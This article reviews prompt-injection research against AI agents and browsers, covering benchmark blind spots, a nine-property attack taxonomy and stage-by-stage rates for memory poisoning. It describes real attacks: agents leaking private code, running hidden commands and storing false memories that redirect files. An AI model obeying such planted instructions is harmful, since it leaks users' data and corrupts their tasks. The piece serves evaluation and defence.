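The researcher argues that attackers choose what to try. An attacker needs only one kind of attack that works, and the testers may never have included it. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model that resists one kind of attacker's goal also resists others. In its example, a user asks for a workshop announcement based on notes that give a start time of 10 a.m. An attacker could try to make the assistant drop the announcement and print something unrelated, which is conspicuous. Or the attacker could try to make it give the time as 11 a.m., which would still look like what the user wanted.

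For each task, Gong and colleagues had a language model start from a correct answer and propose incorrect or harmful variations, along with text meant to cause them. They used further model checks and human reviewers to confirm that the variations were incorrect or harmful. They tested seven models on tasks from ten language datasets and two agent benchmarks. They fixed the attacks beforehand and allowed three attempts per task, whether the attacker's goal was close to the user's task or unrelated to it.

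On the language tasks, attacks aimed at an incorrect answer succeeded 9.3 to 35.8 percentage points more often than the unrelated attacks, and those aimed at a harmful answer succeeded 1.7 to 17.3 points more often. The result for Meta-SecAlign-70B, whose developers trained it to resist planted instructions, is the most worrying. Unrelated attacks succeeded against it 3.2% of the time, compared with 18.4% for attacks aimed at a harmful answer and 36.7% for those aimed at an incorrect one. The seven models also ranked differently under the two sets of attacks, so a buyer's choice could depend on which outcomes the testers had thought of.

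Extra tries can't explain the gap, because every method had three. The model that wrote the attacks knew the user's request and an acceptable answer, which might explain part of the gap. An attacker who leaves a comment for strangers usually knows neither. A wrong start time does less harm than a stolen login code, and none of these tests used a browser. But the results show that a low rate on one set of goals is weak evidence of a low rate on another.

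*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) finds a related weakness in five existing benchmarks, which all use template attacks not adapted to the particular task. A defence can therefore lower the attack success rate by refusing broadly. Four of the five benchmarks rely mainly on fixed rules, such as matching text or function calls, to decide whether an attack worked. The survey warns that such rules miss some successful attacks and make the rate too low.

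*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) sorts attacks on language models in general into 24 combinations of target and technique, and finds that six public benchmarks leave at least 18 of them without any standard test. HarmBench, which tests whether people can get harmful answers out of a model, covers none of the combinations that the agent benchmarks InjecAgent and AgentDojo cover. Companies' private tests may fill some of these gaps, but outsiders can't check them.

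### Nine properties of an attack

Chang and colleagues, who include researchers at Microsoft, the University of New South Wales and ETH Zurich, classify planted text more finely, using nine properties with two categories each. They include a property only if changing it affects which defences can work.

| Property | Usual category | Less common category |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The system treats it as untrusted | The system treats it as trusted |
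| Number of pieces | One text holds the whole attack | Several texts work together |
| Visibility | The user can see the text | The user's view leaves it out |
| Readability | A reviewer can understand it directly | A reviewer must first translate or decode it |
| Condition | It always applies | It applies only if something is true |
| Lasting change | It affects the current session | It changes the agent's memory or settings |
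| Subject | Unrelated to the user's task | Related to the user's task |
| Effect | It changes which actions the agent takes | It changes only the content of an action or answer |
| User's task | The attacker wants it to fail | The attacker wants it to finish as normal |

They first classified six published attacks on real systems.

| System | What the attack did | Less common categories |
|---|---|---|
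| An agent connected to GitHub | Published private code while handling a public issue | Related subject, task finishes |
| Claude with an installed skill (a file of extra instructions) | Ran a command that the skill's reader couldn't see | Trusted source, hidden text |
| An AI command-line tool on a Mac | Leaked spreadsheet rows through its own output | Condition, content only |
| Claude operating a computer | Ran a harmful command from a setup guide | Needs decoding, related subject, task finishes |
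| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Saved a malicious instruction in its memory | Condition, lasting change, content only, task finishes |
| Devin, a coding agent | Exposed its files to the internet after reading two pages | Several texts |

Each of the six has at least one of the less common categories. But Chang and colleagues chose them to differ from one another, so they don't show which categories are most common among real attacks.

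None of the six is an attack on a consumer AI browser, but some browser attacks fit the scheme well. Zenity's attack on Atlas through a comment on X put further instructions on a second page, as the attack on Devin did, so it belongs under "several texts". Zenity's calendar attacks on Comet let the user's task finish. CometJacking does not fit, because Chang and colleagues leave out instructions that arrive as the user's own request. The scheme also has no property for which accounts are open or whether an attack moves from one website to another, and both were decisive in the browser disclosures.

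### What nine benchmarks leave out

Chang and colleagues classified nine benchmarks, including WASP, AgentDojo and the Gray Swan competition. Most of the attacks are visible, contained in a single text, easy to read, unconditional and limited to the current session. Other kinds of attack appear mainly in benchmarks built to study them.

LLMail-Inject, a public challenge to attack an email assistant, produced 208,095 different attack texts. But Chang and colleagues could describe the challenge with only four scenarios, which specify the attacker's goal and the intended effect.

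They also checked which properties appear together. Nine properties make 36 pairs, and each pair has four possible combinations of categories, for a total of 144. The nine benchmarks together leave 19 of these (13.2%) untested. Of the 36 combinations of two less common categories, 15 (41.7%) are untested, compared with four of the other 108.

The nine properties allow 2⁹ = 512 complete descriptions of an attack. A benchmark could cover all 144 pairs with six well-chosen cases and still leave out 506 of those descriptions.

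### Forty rewritten cases

To test whether filling a gap changes a score, Chang and colleagues took the 40 user tasks from AgentDojo's office section and picked one attack at random for each. They then had a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, rewrite the cases so that each attack applied only under a condition, concerned the subject of the user's task and changed only the content of the agent's actions or answer.

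None of the original attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6-Luna, run without any added defence, but seven of the 40 rewritten ones did (17.5%). The 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 9% to 32%.

The original cases also didn't reveal differences between defences, because attacks failed against all of them. On the rewritten cases, attack success rates with four added defences ranged from 2.5% to 20%. CaMeL, which keeps the agent's planning apart from untrusted content, had the lowest rate, but the agent finished only 27.5% of the users' tasks. PromptArmor, which uses a language model to remove planted text before the agent reads it, had a rate of 7.5%, and the agent finished 90% of the tasks.

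Chang and colleagues chose Luna partly because none of the original attacks had worked on it, so its attack success rate could only rise or stay at zero. But the rate also rose on two models they tested later, from 5% to 25% on Llama 3.3 70B and from zero to 45% on GPT-4o mini. Rewriting the cases could change the user's task, the attacker's goal and the rule for success along with the three properties, so Chang and colleagues warn that the comparison doesn't isolate the properties' effect. Still, a zero on the original cases did not reliably predict a zero on slightly different ones.

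### How researchers multiply stage rates

A score for one stage can also mislead readers who take it as a measure of the whole attack. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) divides attacks on AI applications into seven stages, starting with getting in and ending with the attacker's final aim. The stages in between include gaining more access and spreading to other systems. The paper argues that an application that is easy to break into is less of a risk if attackers can't gain a lasting foothold or reach powerful actions.

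Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, measured the stages of one attack and multiplied them. They studied assistants that save facts about a user for later conversations. The attacker puts text in a document or web page so that the assistant saves a false fact, such as a preference for sending files to a certain address. The attack succeeds if three things happen:

1. Injection: the assistant saves the false memory.
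2. Retrieval: the system brings that memory into a later conversation.
3. Use: the assistant acts on it as the attacker intended.

The overall success rate is

injection rate × retrieval rate among saved memories × use rate among retrieved memories

Their GPT-5.5 results show how this works for false memories meant to change what an agent does. Each row starts from 100 attempted attacks.

| Later request | Saved | Retrieved | Used | Overall |
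|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related to the false memory | 79 of 100 | 78 of 79 | 65 of 78 | 65% |
| Unrelated to it | 85 of 100 | 17 of 85 | 2 of 17 | 2% |

Each rate covers only the cases that passed the previous stage, so multiplying the rates gives the exact overall rate. Attacks that failed at the first stage still count among the 100, which lowers the overall rate.

A test that skips the first stage can overstate the risk, as it did for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When Pulipaka and colleagues planted false memories themselves, Sonnet acted on them in 60% of related tasks. But in the full attack it saved the false memory in only three of 100 cases, so the overall rate was 3%.

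The researchers also tried some of their successful attacks by hand on the public websites of three assistants. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the false memory in 24 of 25 cases, and Kimi did so in 22. This confirms that the weakness exists in real products, but it doesn't give a success rate for them, because the researchers retried only attacks that had already worked.

A saved memory can also have many chances to do harm, so a rate per request is not a rate per user. Of the 85 memories in the bottom row of the table, two (2.4%) affected an unrelated request. If every later request had the same independent chance of being affected, a saved memory would affect at least one of 50 requests about 70% of the time. The chances are probably not independent, because some memories have nothing to do with anything their user asks.

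### A worked estimate

The same method can turn a browser benchmark's score into a rough estimate for real users. Every input in this example is invented. An attacker leaves a comment in a discussion thread, and the attack works only if the reader has a particular account open.

- A benchmark in which the agent always reads the text, with the needed account open, reports that 10% of attacks are completed.
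- 5% of the thread's readers use the browser's assistant on it.
- When they do, the text that reaches the model includes the comment 80% of the time.
- Half of these readers have the needed account open.

The chance that a given reader becomes a victim is

0.05 × 0.80 × 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.002

or 0.2%, which is 20 victims among 10,000 readers. The benchmark's rate is 50 times as high as the rate per reader. Among the 500 readers who use the assistant on the thread, the chance is 4%, so an estimate has to name the group it describes.

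Changing one input at a time shows how much the estimate depends on each.

| Change | Chance per reader | Victims among 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2% | 20 |
| 20% of readers use the assistant, not 5% | 0.8% | 80 |
| 20% of page reads include the comment, not 80% | 0.05% | 5 |
| 10% have the account open, not 50% | 0.04% | 4 |
| The benchmark's rate is 1%, not 10% | 0.02% | 2 |
| The benchmark's rate is 40%, not 10% | 0.8% | 80 |

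The estimate is proportional to each input, so the least certain input adds the most uncertainty. If the 10% came from 10 successes in 100 runs, sampling error alone would put the true rate between about 6% and 17%, or 11 to 35 victims. If the share of readers who used the assistant could be anywhere from 1% to 25%, the estimate would range from 4 to 100 victims. In that case, a survey of users' habits would improve the estimate more than another thousand benchmark runs.

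The 40% row covers the researcher's objection. If the attacker used a kind of text that the benchmark left out, and it worked 40% of the time, there would be 80 victims, but the published score would still be 10%.

### When the factors depend on each other

Multiplying four separately measured rates gives the right answer only if they are independent, or if each is measured on the people and pages left after the earlier steps. In the worked estimate, people who use an assistant on a discussion thread may also tend to stay signed in to their accounts. If 90% of them had the account open, there would be 36 victims, even if only half of all readers had it open.

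Multiplying the averages can also overestimate the number of victims. Suppose the 10,000 readers divide evenly between a short thread and a long one. On the short thread, 1% of readers use the assistant and the comment always reaches the model. On the long thread, 9% use it, but the browser cuts the page short and the comment reaches the model only 60% of the time. The averages are still 5% and 80%, but the number of victims falls from 20 to 16 because people use the assistant most where the comment is least likely to reach the model.

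In Pulipaka and colleagues' GPT-5.5 table, the simple averages of the two rows are 82% for saving, about 59% for retrieval and about 48% for use. Their product is 23%, but the actual rate is 67 out of 200 cases, or about 34%. The product is too low because a related request makes both retrieval and use more likely.

Some published success rates already combine the chance that an agent reaches the injected text with the chance that the attack then works. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents*, the drop in success at later positions includes runs that never reached the text. Applying that drop and then multiplying by a separate exposure rate would count the missed exposures twice.

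Results from users of the same browser aren't independent either. In the worked estimate, 200 readers meet every condition except that the attack works. If each run independently had a 10% chance of success, there would usually be 12 to 28 victims. But if one comment in ten always worked on that browser and the rest never did, there would be 200 victims one time in ten and none otherwise. The average would still be 20. An attacker who had tested comments beforehand would post one that worked.

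### A reporting form for evaluators

Chang and colleagues provide checklists that ask benchmark developers to report which categories and combinations they cover and which they deliberately left out. Evaluators of AI browsers need a few more entries. The form below is filled in for an invented benchmark. Its 1,000 runs are spread evenly over ten scenarios, and the agent doesn't always reach the injected text.

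| Entry | Example | Mistake it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Product, version, dates and settings | A shipped browser, one version, 1 to 5 May, default settings | Applying a bare model's score to a product |
| Who could have written the text | Anyone with a free forum account | Giving a commenter the powers of a site's owner |
| The user's request, and whether the attacker knew it | A page summary, known in advance | Applying the score to requests that the attacker couldn't predict |
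| Accounts open | Forum and email | Taking a missing account for resistance |
| Kinds of attack included and left out | Single visible comments; no second page, no changes to memory | Taking a low score for general safety |
| Drafts and feedback | 20 drafts per scenario, with the agent's replies visible; the best one used in every run | Confusing the chance of finding a working text with the chance that it works |
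| Runs, exposures, first steps and completions | 1,000, 800, 240 and 80 | Mixing up denominators or stages |
| Results by scenario | All 80 completions in two of the ten scenarios | Missing a weak scenario behind a low average |

The software around the model can change the result as much as the model does. Pulipaka and colleagues passed the same conversations to five programs that decide what an assistant should remember. The assistant saved a false memory in 24% to 64% of cases, depending on the program.

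The counts in the seventh line would prevent two errors in the worked estimate. The right input is 80 completions out of 800 exposures, or 10%. Using 80 out of 1,000 would count missed exposures twice and give 16 victims. Using the 240 first steps instead of the 80 completions would give 60 victims, three times the correct number. The second error is realistic because pop-ups in Huang and colleagues' tests also drew about three times as many first clicks as completed attacks.

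The last line shows that the 10% doesn't hold in the two weak scenarios. Each had 80 exposures and 40 completions, so attacks there succeeded half the time after exposure. An attacker who can choose the scenario would get that rate, which raises the worked estimate from 20 victims to 100.

Testers can fill in the whole form from their own records. Browser makers can measure how many readers use the assistant on a page and how often the model receives a given comment, but testers can't. If a maker published how many pages its agent had read and how many of them contained planted text, outsiders would have a first estimate of exposure.
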